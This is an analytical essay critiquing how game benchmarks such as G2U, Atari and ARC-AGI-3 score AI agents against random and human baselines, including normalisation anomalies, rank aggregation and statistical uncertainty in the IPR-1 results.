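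Motion is harder to capture because CLIP receives one still frame at a time. A ball moving up and a ball moving down can produce the same image. The stated aim of the curiosity level is to uncover regularities in a game's dynamics and causal mechanisms. But an agent that compared how a ball bounces at different speeds would earn credit only for the different positions the ball reached, not for the speeds it tried.

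Limbeck and colleagues proved that their measures are stable, meaning that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the result. This is useful for evaluating generated images, since a little noise shouldn't make them appear more diverse. In a game, however, a small visual change can be important. A key icon in the corner of the screen may mean that the player can now finish the level, but if CLIP gives the screens with and without the icon nearly the same embedding, the score will barely change.

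It is also unclear how well CLIP represents old console games. The supplement to *IPR-1* reports a related test in which a world model using V-JEPA 2's encoder, pretrained on internet video, predicted the features of future frames with a cosine similarity of 0.889 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.989 using an encoder trained from scratch on the games. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to a gap between real-world video and games, and CLIP also learned mainly from images outside their games. This is only indirect evidence against CLIP, because each world model predicted its own encoder's features, and features can be easy to predict because they contain less detail.

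### World models outscore people on curiosity

Zhang and colleagues rescale curiosity in the same way as survival, with random play at 0 and people at 1 in each game. In the main results of *IPR-1*, all three world models average more than 1 when trained for curiosity:

| Player | Average curiosity score |
|---|---|
| Random play | 0 |
| Human players | 1 |
| DreamerV3, trained for curiosity | 1.161 |
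| Genie, trained for curiosity | 1.374 |
| V-JEPA 2, trained for curiosity | 1.402 |

On average across games, V-JEPA 2's lead over random play was 1.4 times the human lead.

These numbers might accurately describe how widely each player explored. People who already know how platform games work may head straight for the exit without trying to explore. If so, the human score is a poor standard for exploration.

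The score may instead mostly reflect changes on the screen that have little to do with exploration. The supplement describes V-JEPA 2 as prone to idling, so its high score is surprising. It may have idled in some games and explored widely in others, and the version trained for curiosity may have idled less. But an idle agent can see plenty of variety in a game that scrolls by itself or plays a demonstration when left alone. Watching the highest-scoring episodes would help settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues could also run the idle agent here to see how high it scores on curiosity without touching the controls.

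Rescaling can also distort these averages when the human score is barely above random play, because it divides each agent's lead over random play by the human lead. Suppose random play gets a raw score of 5.3 in a game, a person who heads straight for the exit gets 5.4, and an agent gets 8.0. The agent's rescaled score is 27, and a few games like this could raise its average considerably.

Random play can also reach odd places that a sensible player would avoid, so the human lead may well be negative in some games. If the person in this example had scored 5.2, the agent's rescaled score would be (8.0 − 5.3)/(5.2 − 5.3), or −27. By the raw measure, the agent explored far more than the person or random play, but its rescaled score would be far below random play's. The supplement's table of game points contains real cases like this for the utility score.

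### Utility: the distance from random to human

For utility, the supplement to *IPR-1* first reduces each game to a single number. Depending on the game, this may be the points earned, success or failure, the finishing time, or a count of items or checkpoints. It then computes

utility = (score_agent − score_rand) / (score_human − score_rand + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The main text gives the same formula without ε.

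In *After Burner*, for example, random play earned 8,680 points, the human reference was 365,710 and IPR earned 238,000. IPR's utility is its gain over random play, 229,320, divided by the human gain, 357,030, or 0.64. GPT-4o earned 492,760 points, which gives it a utility of 1.36. These utilities would be the same if the game had awarded ten times as many points for everything, so the formula solves the basic problem of comparing games that use different units.

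The utility formula doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. When finishing sooner is better, Zhang and colleagues "invert and rescale time", which can be done in more than one way. Suppose random play finishes a race in 200 seconds, a person in 100 and an agent in 50. The agent's utility is 1.5 if we count the seconds saved, but 3 if we use one divided by the time.

The formula also keeps the weight that the game's designers gave to particular events. In a Super Nintendo platform game that the table lists as "SuperTro.", the human reference is 30,012 points. PPO scored 30,130 and DQN 26,132, but no other agent scored more than 45. The game presumably awards a very large bonus somewhere, and an agent that misses it gets a utility of almost 0, even if it plays the rest of the game well.

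A high utility score is also weaker evidence of long-term planning than the name of the top level suggests. A shooter may award points for every hit, so quick reactions can earn plenty of them. IPR averages 0.493 on utility, even though the main text of *IPR-1* lists its "short-horizon imagination" as a limitation. Its world model learned from five-step sequences, but includes a learned estimate of the rewards that will follow, so IPR can take some account of rewards beyond the steps it imagines. Still, the result suggests that an agent can do fairly well on utility in these games without explicitly working out a long plan.

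### When random play beats the human reference

The formula assumes that the human reference is higher than the random score. In ten of the 200 games in the supplement's table it is lower. The denominator is then negative and turns the scale upside down, so that earning more points gives an agent a lower utility score. (The human figures come from short recordings, which may help to explain how this happened.)

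The table shows three of these games and a *Streets of Rage* game in which the human reference is ahead by only 20 points. The utility scores are calculated from the formula without ε or clipping.

| Game | Random play | Human | IPR's points | IPR's utility | DreamerV3's points | DreamerV3's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TransBot* | 492 | 70 | 600 | −0.26 | 120 | 0.88 |
| *Darius Force* | 300 | 50 | 400 | −0.40 | 0 | 1.20 |
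| *Fantasy Zone* | 68 | 18 | 400 | −6.64 | 6 | 1.24 |
| *Streets of Rage* | 980 | 1,000 | 6,580 | 280 | 0 | −49 |

In *TransBot*, IPR earned more points than any other player in the table, including the human, but received the lowest utility score. GPT-5 earned 112 points, the fewest of any agent, but received the highest utility score among the agents, 0.90. In *Darius Force*, DreamerV3 scored no points but received a utility score of 1.20. The supplement describes values above 1 as "super-human success on the game's causal objectives".

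In three more games the human and random scores are equal, so the denominator is just ε. In one of them, a *Defender* game, both scores are 600 and IPR earned 1,800. If ε were 0.001, IPR's utility would be 1.2 million.

In *Streets of Rage*, the human score is higher than the random score, as it should be, but the gap is so small that the result is still absurd. A utility of 280 means that IPR's lead over random play was 280 times the human lead, not that IPR was 280 times as good as a person. A slightly higher human score would have changed the figure drastically. If the person had earned 1,100 points instead of 1,000, IPR's utility would have been about 47.

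According to the supplement, the scores are "optionally clipped to a reasonable range for robustness", but it doesn't give the range. Clipping limits the distortion from *Streets of Rage* and the three ties, but it can't correct the reversed games. With limits of 0 and 1, IPR would get 0 in *TransBot* and DreamerV3 would keep its 0.88, even though DreamerV3 earned a fifth as many points as IPR.

If the published averages come from the scores in this table, Zhang and colleagues must have clipped the scores or left out some games. IPR's 280 in *Streets of Rage* would alone add 1.4 to its average over 200 games, far more than the reported average of 0.493. The ten reversed games would together lower the average by only about 0.11.

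Some games seem to be missing from the main results, although neither the main text nor the supplement states a rule for excluding any. The results include the percentage of games in which each method finished in the top three. With 200 games, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.5, but the list includes 0.6% and 1.8%. All the percentages fit a total of 164 games.

The 36 missing games might include the ten reversed games and the three ties, but that would leave 23 unexplained. Removing only those 13 would keep *Streets of Rage*, where the human reference is slightly ahead of random play. A better rule would drop any game in which the human lead over random play is no larger than the normal variation between runs. Researchers would need repeated scores from both players to apply it, and the table gives only one for each.

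## Human players as the reference point

In a human-normalised score, such as G2U's utility score, "human level" means the level of the people the researchers tested. For Atari, the usual reference is a professional games tester whom DeepMind employed for its 2015 work on DQN. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compared agents with world records instead. The G2U reference comes from two or three players per game. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation recruited nearly 500 members of the public.

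| Reference | Who played | Time with the game | What counts as human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari tester | One professional | Two hours of practice | Average score over about 20 later episodes |
| Atari records | The record holder in each game | No limit | Highest registered score |
| G2U | Two people, or three if their scores differ by more than about 1.5 times | Four minutes of recorded play | Average score |
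| ARC-AGI-3 | About ten people per game, all new to it | Up to 30 minutes | Median number of actions among those who completed the level |

Researchers disagree on how good the Atari tester was. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) labels the tester's scores "expert" (the quotation marks are in the original), while Toromanoff and colleagues call them the beginner baseline.

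### The same agent above and below human level

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) lists average scores of 1.7 for random play, 30.5 for the tester and 385.5 for DQN. Measured against the tester, DQN's score is

(385.5 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 13.3

The world record is 864 points. With the record in place of the tester's score, the result is

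(385.5 − 1.7) / (864 − 1.7) = 0.45

On the same games, DQN scores either 13 times as far above random play as a person does or less than half as far, depending on how it is compared with human players.

*Breakout* is fairly typical. Toromanoff and colleagues found records for 58 of their 61 games, and the median record was about 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score. The mean ratio was 993, but *Video Pinball* accounts for about 85% of it, because the tester beat random play in that game by fewer than 2,000 points and the record is over 89 million. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, had a median score of 2.0 when scaled to the tester and 0.042 when scaled to the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also argues for using records, after a later agent had beaten the tester in all 57 games of the standard set.

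A world record is the right reference for a claim that an agent plays better than any person. For most other purposes it is harsh, because it compares one person's best run with the agent's average over many episodes. The record holder's own average would presumably fall short of the record.

Record holders also played for hours, whereas researchers often stop an agent after 30 minutes, and sometimes after five. In *Atlantis*, a trained agent may never die, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues trained an agent called Rainbow-IQN. It beat the record in none of the 58 games when they stopped it after five minutes, in one after 30 minutes, and in four with no time limit.

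The starting position also matters. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports DQN's scores for episodes that begin at the normal start of the game, with a short random delay, and for episodes that begin at a position a human player had reached. Moving from the normal start to the human positions lowered DQN's score from 0.43 to 0.07 in *Alien* and from 0.70 to slightly below random play in *Asterix*, but raised it from 2.5 to 6.9 in *Assault*. The falls suggest that DQN had learned to handle the situations its own play led to, but had learned much less about the rest of the game.

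Human scores can vary just as much. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), DeepMind's earlier DQN paper, used the median score a person achieved after about two hours of play. For *Space Invaders* that was 3,690 points, more than twice the 1,669 that Toromanoff and colleagues list for the tester. An agent that scored 2,500 would be above human level by the tester's score but well below it by the 2013 score.

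### Two players and four minutes

G2U's human reference depends heavily on who the players were, because there were only two per game. The supplement to *IPR-1* describes the third player as a way to cover more strategies and avoid overfitting to one style of play. That is a sensible aim for training data, but it doesn't make the third-player rule a good check on the human reference.

The rule compares the players' raw scores, while the normalised score depends on how far each player scored above random play. Suppose random play earns 900 points and the two people earn 1,000 and 1,400. Their scores differ by a factor of 1.4, so nobody recruits a third player. But one person beat random play by 100 points and the other by 500. An agent with 1,200 points would score 3 against the weaker player, 0.6 against the stronger one, and exactly 1 against their average. The rule also doesn't flag cases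 where two people have similar scores but both do worse than random play, which may have happened in some of the ten games where the human reference is below the random one.

Short recordings can also distort survival scores. If human lifetimes are measured from these recordings, none can exceed four minutes, even if the player was in no danger when the recording stopped. Suppose random play lasts one minute, the human recording lasts four, and an agent survives for eight. The agent's survival score would be (8 − 1)/(4 − 1), or about 2.3, even though the person might have kept going for an hour.

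New players also improve quickly in four minutes. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues found that beginners averaged 356 points in their first episode of *Frostbite*, a game about jumping between ice floes, and reached roughly 1,000 after about five minutes of play. A group that first read the game's original manual averaged 1,848 in their first episode, and a group that first watched less than a minute and a half of video of someone else playing averaged 1,144. An agent that matches G2U's human players therefore plays like a beginner if those players were new to the game, but may be several times better than a beginner if they had practised or read the instructions.

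### How fast people learn

Tsividis and colleagues compared how quickly people and reinforcement-learning agents learn Atari games, whereas researchers usually report only how well an agent plays after very long training. They recruited 127 people online for four games, two in which people did better than a fully trained agent and two in which the agent did better. Each person played one unfamiliar game for at least 15 minutes, knowing only which keys to use.

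People did better than random play within the first minute. In three of the games they reached the tester's level within 15 minutes, although this compares each person's best score so far with the tester's average. The agent, an improved version of DQN, was scored after 46, 115 and 920 hours of play. In all four games, people passed its 115-hour score within a few minutes.

Tsividis and colleagues point out that this comparison isn't fair, because people start with a working visual system and the agent has to learn to see from scratch. But it does show how little a final score reveals about learning. A person after 15 minutes and an agent after 920 hours may have the same score, but only the person has shown an ability to work out a new game quickly.

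A follow-up experiment covered many more games. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested 300 people on 90 small games with four to six levels each. They drew every object as a plain coloured block, so that nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its appearance. They then measured learning efficiency as

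κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

In one five-level game, the player has to catch butterflies before they touch all the cocoons on the screen. The best human players won all five levels within 1,000 steps, which gives a learning efficiency (κ) of at least 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. The improved DQN won four levels in 20,000 steps at its fastest, for a κ of 0.8 × 4/20,000, or 0.00016. The agent completed 80% as many levels as these people but learned about 3% as efficiently, and this was one of its better games. In 67 of the 90 games, people were more than 100 times as efficient as the agent. They generally finished within 1,000 actions, when such an agent is still pressing buttons more or less at random.

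Tsividis and colleagues also built an agent, EMPA, which guesses a game's rules, tests those guesses, and uses them to plan. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 of the 90 games. However, EMPA received a list of the objects and their positions instead of an image, and it had built-in knowledge of the kinds of rules a game might have. Its success shows how useful such knowledge is, and that κ measures the knowledge a player starts with as well as how well it learns during the game.

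G2U's utility formula scores a given number of points the same way whether or not the agent trained on the games, so G2U doesn't measure how quickly an agent learns.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 makes speed of learning part of the score. It consists of 135 abstract games designed to differ from one another and from existing video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The games have no instructions, words or familiar symbols. They are turn-based, so nothing happens until the player acts. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

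For each level, the foundation compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* places the square outside the cap, which would allow scores up to 132%, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%.) Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has 5/15. Another cap stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient in the others.

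A completion score would give full marks to any agent that finished every level, even if it had tried every possible move along the way. With this score, an agent that finished every level using three times the baseline number of actions would get 11%. The count includes the moves the agent used to find out how the game works, so trial and error lowers the score. This matters because the two best entries in a 2025 preview competition worked largely by searching through as many actions as they could.

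Efficiency figures can also mislead when reported without completion rates. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games. On those levels, its median number of actions was 0.77 times the human baseline. That median leaves out the 40 levels it failed to clear, and its overall score was only 59.4%.

### Who sets the ARC-AGI-3 baseline

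The ARC Prize Foundation tested people in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Everyone saw each game for the first time. The foundation had collected plenty of data from people playing online, but did not use it for the baseline because some of them might have played the games before.

About ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can. The figures for the 25 public games in the foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players finished one game, while only two of 14 finished another. The private games, which the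 foundation uses for official scores, are harder.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When an even number of people complete a level, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so if only two people complete it, the one who took more actions sets the baseline. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but found that a single lucky choice early in a level could determine how everyone else scored.

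A commenter on the forum LessWrong, momom2, objects that this method defines human performance as 100% without considering how many people fail. This is a good objection to comparing "100% for humans" with an AI's average score, because many of the people would have scored far below 100%. AI GameStore, another game benchmark, avoids the problem because its human reference is the median score of everyone who played the game, from a pool of 106 people recruited online, according to *VISTA* (2026).

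Leaving out the people who failed probably makes ARC-AGI-3 harder for AI, because the players who reach the last levels tend to be the ones who understood the game best, and the AI has to match their median. Beating this baseline is therefore harder than reaching "human level" in the sense of matching a typical person.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, in one of two harnesses, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It also finished nearly all the games, so the result covers more than a few levels that happened to suit it. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. It now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

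Astra's lead over human players is in the number of actions used, which doesn't measure effort because reasoning between moves isn't counted. Running the model on 55 games cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. People had a time limit and a bonus for finishing, but no bonus for saving moves. Trying a move was often quicker for them than thinking it through, so some of the difference may reflect what each player had reason to use sparingly.

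Even so, Astra had to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games from very little experience, which is much better evidence of goal-directed reasoning than a high score after hundreds of hours of training. It is weaker evidence of physical intuition because, although some of the games involve gravity, momentum or bouncing, a player who can stop and calculate before every move doesn't need to anticipate anything quickly.

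## Rankings of agents across hundreds of games

In its main results, *IPR-1* ranks 28 agents alongside random play and human players, for a total of 30 entries. Eight models appear three times each because Zhang and colleagues trained or prompted one version of each to survive, one to explore and one to reach goals. They then scored every version on all three levels. The other four agents are IPR, two imitation agents, and the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B model at IPR's core. The table gives the average scores of ten entries.

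| Entry | Survival | Curiosity | Utility | Overall rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.8 |
| IPR | 0.252 | 1.173 | 0.493 | 4.9 |
| DQN, trained for curiosity | 0.131 | 0.772 | 0.424 | 10.6 |
| DreamerV3, trained for curiosity | 0.108 | 1.161 | 0.235 | 10.7 |
| PPO, trained for survival | 0.125 | 0.233 | 0.588 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5, prompted for survival | 0.140 | 0.127 | 0.263 | 13.3 |
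| GPT-5, prompted for utility | 0.108 | 0.185 | 0.371 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.176 | 18.2 |
| V-JEPA 2, trained for curiosity | 0.100 | 1.402 | 0.146 | 20.8 |
| Random play | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 26.9 |

### Does IPR surpass GPT-5?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that IPR surpasses GPT-5 overall, although IPR's core model has only 8 billion parameters. They don't define the overall rank, but the published figures match an entry's average place across nine columns. Each of the three levels has one column for the mean score, one for the average rank and one for the share of games in which the entry finished in the top three.

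The claim is correct by this measure. IPR's overall rank is 4.9, and the best GPT-5 version's is 13.3. IPR also has a higher mean than every GPT-5 version on all three levels. Its lead doesn't depend on its strong survival results, because without those three columns its average place would be 6.7, still the best of any agent.

The claim is weaker for utility, the level that Zhang and colleagues associate with goal-directed reasoning. At that level, GPT-5 prompted for utility has a better average rank than IPR (7.8 against 8.5) and finishes in the top three more often (26.2% of games against 22.0%). All three PPO versions also beat IPR in every utility column. Among the 28 agents, IPR's mean is first for survival and fifth for both curiosity and utility.

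IPR also has only one row, and the paper doesn't say whether one policy or several produced its results. If the row combines three versions, each scored on the level it was meant for, the fair comparison is with a GPT-5 row built the same way. That GPT-5 row would have an overall rank of about 9.4 instead of 13.3, so IPR would still be ahead, but by much less.

IPR was trained on these games and GPT-5 wasn't, so the ranking can't show which is better at working out an unfamiliar game. Comparing IPR with Qwen3-VL-8B, which also wasn't trained on the games, is more informative. IPR's mean scores are 2.4 times as high for survival, 3.6 times for curiosity and 2.8 times for utility, so something in its training and design helped with these games.

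The points table in the supplement to *IPR-1* is hard to reconcile with the paper's main utility ranking. IPR earned more points than GPT-5 in 145 of the 200 games, the same number in 28 and fewer in 27. In each of those 27 games, at most two of the other 11 players finished between GPT-5 and IPR. With that record, IPR should have a much better average utility rank than GPT-5, but in the main results its rank is worse than those of two of the three GPT-5 versions. Accounting for the games with a reversed utility scale would turn nine of IPR's wins into losses, which probably isn't enough to explain the difference. The table has a single GPT-5 column, and the supplement doesn't say which version it is or whether the main results use the same runs.

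### What the mean and the ranks measure

The mean reflects how far apart the scores are, so an agent that does 20 times as well as a person in one game can do badly in many others and still have a high mean. Average rank ignores these gaps, so a win by one point counts as much as a win by a million. The top-three share measures how often an agent excels, but it ignores everything below third place and so doesn't help distinguish a mediocre agent from a terrible one.

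V-JEPA 2 trained for curiosity has the highest mean curiosity score, 1.402, but its average rank is 15.6, almost exactly the middle of 30 places. The human players have a mean of only 1 but by far the best average rank, 7.9; the next best is 12.4. People therefore seem to have explored more widely than the world models in most games, and a minority of very high scores seems to have raised the world models' means.

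Utility scores follow a similar pattern. All six versions of V-JEPA 2 and Genie have a positive mean, so they beat random play on average, but they also have a worse average rank than random play. A researcher choosing an agent for one unknown game from this suite might reasonably prefer the random one.

The survival results are the strangest, because IPR's mean is about a quarter of the human mean but its average rank is better (2.6 against 5.7). Ranks ignore the size of a loss, so a person who narrowly loses to ten agents falls ten places, while an agent that loses heavily to one person falls only one. This can produce a difference in this direction, but one this large is hard to explain.

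IPR finished in the top three in 72.0% of games and the human players in 46.3%. So in at least 25.7% of games, IPR was in the top three and the human players weren't. IPR must have outlived them in those games, which normally means a score above 1. Those games alone should add more than 0.257 to its mean, but its mean over all games is 0.252. Its scores in the remaining games must therefore average slightly below 0, the level of random play, even though it usually ranked near the top in them too.

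Random play may have outlived the human reference in some games. The survival scale would then be reversed there, as the utility scale is in ten games, and an agent that survived a long time would get a negative score. This is plausible because in the first preprint of *IPR-1*, from November 2025, random play averaged 0.541 for survival and people averaged 0.764, on a scale that didn't set random play to 0 and people to 1. With averages that close, random play could easily have outlasted people in a fair number of games. If so, the mean of 0.252 understates how long IPR survived, and its better rank partly reflects short human recordings.

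### How the other entrants affect a rank

An agent's average rank can change even when it plays exactly the same way. Suppose agents A, B and C play ten games. In seven, A comes first, B second and C third. In the other three, B comes first, C second and A third. A's average rank is (7 × 1 + 3 × 3)/10 = 1.6, and B's is (7 × 2 + 3 × 1)/10 = 1.7, so A leads.

If we add two more versions of C that always finish just behind the original, B's ranks stay the same. A still wins seven games but drops from third to fifth in the other three, so its average rank becomes (7 × 1 + 3 × 5)/10 = 2.2. B now leads A comfortably, although neither agent has played differently.

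| Agent | Average rank with one version of C | Average rank with three versions of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Versions of eight models make up 24 of the 28 agents in G2U, so this could matter a lot. In a game that suits PPO, its three versions can take the first three places. IPR would then come fourth and miss the top three, even though only one method had beaten it. The effect can also favour IPR, because a rival that has a bad game can fall behind all three weak versions of GPT-4o and lose three places.

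Ties also complicate the rankings, since an average of 5.7 entries per game count as being in the top three for utility (the shares add up to about 568%). Random play is in the top three in 12.8% of games, presumably because many agents score the same few points, or none. The curiosity shares add up to only 247.5%, though three places in every game should give at least 300%, perhaps because some games have no curiosity score.

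Comparing two agents directly avoids the problem, because adding a third doesn't change how often the first beats the second. By the points reported in the supplement, IPR beats PPO in 106 games, loses in 85 and ties in nine, yet PPO leads in all the utility columns. PPO often wins by large margins, such as 20,800 points to 600 in *Phelios*, which helps to explain its higher mean but doesn't so easily explain its better average rank.

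### From 10.4% to 72.0%

In the November 2025 preprint, IPR finished in the top three for survival in 10.4% of games. The figure rose to 72.0% in the version from December 2025 onwards. The summary claim also changed, from IPR matching GPT-5 overall to surpassing it.

The new survival scale can't explain the jump. Rescaling changes every agent's score in a game, but it doesn't change the agents' order unless the human lead is negative. An agent ranked tenth in *Joust* before rescaling is still tenth afterwards.

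The set of games may also have changed. The other entries' survival shares in the preprint are consistent with a total of 86 games, and the later shares with 164. But keeping all 86 games and adding 78 more would not be enough to explain the change in IPR's share either. A share of 10.4% is about nine games out of 86. Even if IPR had finished in the top three in all 78 new games, its share would have risen only to (9 + 78)/164, or 53%.

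Some results on the original games must therefore have changed, or the researchers replaced many of those games. They may have improved IPR, rerun the agents, changed the rivals or corrected a mistake, any of which would be a good reason to publish new figures. The later paper gives the new scale but doesn't mention the earlier result or explain the difference, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better agent.

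It is also odd that the preprint and the later version describe the strengths and weaknesses of the agent families in nearly the same words, even though the two versions report such different numbers for IPR.

### The verdicts on each family

Zhang and colleagues call world models strong at curiosity but weaker at survival and utility, and the mean scores fit this description well. All nine versions have a higher curiosity mean than every other agent except IPR, and none has a utility mean above 0.3. Their average ranks for curiosity are much less favorable, between 12.4 and 15.6.

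Zhang and colleagues write that imitation agents "excel at low-risk survival" but struggle when a task needs exploration or precise control. The two imitation agents have mean survival scores of 0.088 and 0.099, which rank 25th and 21st out of 28. The better of the two, trained from Qwen3-VL-8B, ranks 13th for curiosity and ninth for utility, so by mean score its relative strengths are the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues describe. Its survival score is also slightly lower than the same model's score before training (0.105).

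The ranks partly support the verdict. The Qwen3-VL-8B imitation agent has the fourth-best average survival rank among the 28 agents, and the other imitation agent, ACT, has the sixth-highest top-three share. Perhaps the two agents survive respectably in many games and do very badly in a few. That would justify calling them fairly dependable, but "excel" is too strong.

Zhang and colleagues treat PPO and DQN as a single family that does well when rewards are well shaped and less well without explicit goals. Both have good utility scores, but they differ greatly on curiosity, where PPO's means are between 0.19 and 0.23 and DQN's between 0.62 and 0.86. A verdict on reinforcement learning as a whole hides a larger difference than some of those between families. (PPO trained for curiosity has the highest utility mean of any agent, another sign that these labels need care.)

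The scores give limited support to the claim that prompted vision-language models do well at survival and utility, and clearer support to the claim that they do poorly at curiosity. GPT-5 prompted for survival has the second-highest survival mean, 0.140, but the other eight prompted versions range from 0.079 to 0.108, no better than the world models that Zhang and colleagues call weak at survival. All six PPO and DQN versions have higher utility means than the best prompted model. One version of Qwen3-VL-30B has a curiosity mean of 0.878, but its average curiosity rank is 20.5, so a few games probably account for the high mean.

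A ranking can show which agents in a suite are weak but not why, so the explanations given for these verdicts go further than the scores. Zhang and colleagues say that prompted models plan well but can't predict what will happen on the screen. Low curiosity scores fit this explanation, but they also fit slow reactions, misleading button instructions or a preference for heading straight to the goal.

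### Lessons from Atari

Atari researchers have argued for years about how to average scores across games. A single game, such as *Video Pinball*, can account for most of the mean human-normalised score. Many papers therefore reported the median, the middle score when games are ranked from worst to best. In the standard set of 57 games, an agent could improve hugely in its 28 best games, or fail in its 28 worst, without changing its median.

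Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Extreme scores can't dominate it, and it uses half of the results, whereas the median uses only the middle one or two.

The 13 fighting games in the G2U supplement show how much the choice can matter. The figures below use the utility formula without clipping. The interquartile mean leaves out the three lowest and three highest scores, because three is the nearest whole number to a quarter of 13.

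| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Average rank among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 22.4 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.81 |
| PPO | 10.4 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5 | 2.2 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 2.73 |

IPR's mean score is more than twice PPO's, but PPO is better by every other measure. IPR leads on the mean only because it scores 280 in one *Streets of Rage* game, where the human reference barely beats random play. Without that game, IPR's mean falls to 0.91 and PPO's to 4.2. PPO's mean still depends heavily on *Fist of the North Star*, where it scores almost 35.

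The interquartile mean gives little or no credit for solving the hardest games, which may be what a researcher cares about most, and it can hide a serious failure in a quarter of the suite. It also still depends on human normalisation, because a bad human reference for a game with a middling score stays in the calculation.

Even with outliers removed, some games test nearly the same thing. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) looked for a small set of games that would predict an agent's median score over all 57. Five games (*Battle Zone*, *Double Dunk*, *Name This Game*, *Phoenix* and *Q\*bert*) were enough to estimate it to within about 10%. With ten games, they could recover 80% of the variation in log scores across the whole set. They attribute this to strong correlations between the games.

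Being able to predict overall performance from five games is convenient for anyone with limited computing power, but it also means that the other 52 games add much less evidence about overall performance than their number suggests. Five games may not be enough to evaluate a new kind of agent, because the prediction works for agents like those in the data and a new kind could have quite different strengths.

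Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed a more radical answer, Nash averaging, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. If a suite contains ten near-copies of one game, an ordinary average counts that game ten times. Nash averaging instead sets up a contest in which one player chooses agents that will score well and an opponent chooses tasks on which those agents will score badly. The players' best strategies determine how much weight each agent and task gets. Copies of a task share the weight the original would have had, so adding them doesn't change the result. The same is true for copies of an agent, which would solve the problem of the three versions of PPO.

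Evaluators who use Nash averaging still need to choose a sensible suite of games. The method favors difficult tasks, so it may give no weight to an easy game that every agent handles well. This works for finding an agent without glaring weaknesses, but less well for predicting how an agent will do in a typical game.

G2U uses some of these ideas. It adjusts for random and human play, and it reports average ranks and top-three shares alongside the mean, which limits the influence of outliers. The supplement also mentions optional clipping for utility. The main results include no median or interquartile mean, and they give near-duplicate games the same weight as other games.

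### How certain are the rankings?

Reinforcement learning results depend partly on luck. Two training runs with the same program can produce quite different agents, and one agent's score can vary widely between episodes. Agarwal and colleagues ran several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what a paper with only a few runs would have reported. The median score varied so much between samples that luck could decide which algorithm appeared better.

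They recommend publishing a confidence interval with each overall score. To calculate one, a program draws runs at random within each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval reflects the uncertainty from having few runs, but treats the list of games as fixed.

The main results of *IPR-1* have no confidence intervals, and neither the paper nor its supplement states how many training runs or evaluation episodes they rest on. The supplement defines utility using average scores, but the points in its table look unusually round for averages. Of IPR's 21 scores of at least 1,000 in shooters, 18 are multiples of 50. Single episodes or medians would easily produce such numbers.

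This matters most for survival, where the means of the 27 agents other than IPR all lie between 0.079 and 0.140. A gap of 0.01 between two of them may be due to chance, but it can move an agent several places in the survival ranking, which counts toward the overall rank. IPR's lead of 0.112 over the next agent is much larger than the differences among the rest, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

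The choice of games adds uncertainty, which can be roughly estimated from the points in the supplement. Excluding ties, IPR beat GPT-5 in 84% of games. If the games were a random sample of similar titles, the 95% interval would be about 79% to 90%, a clear lead. IPR beat PPO in 55% of games, with an interval of about 48% to 63%, so these results don't establish which would win more often in another set of such games. Both intervals should be wider because some of the games are closely related.

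## Do the three levels measure different things?

G2U's survival, curiosity and utility scores are useful for diagnosis only if they measure different things. If they do, agents that score well on one should often score poorly on another, and training an agent for one level should raise that level's score more than the other two. The published results allow a rough check of both predictions.

### Three traits, one method

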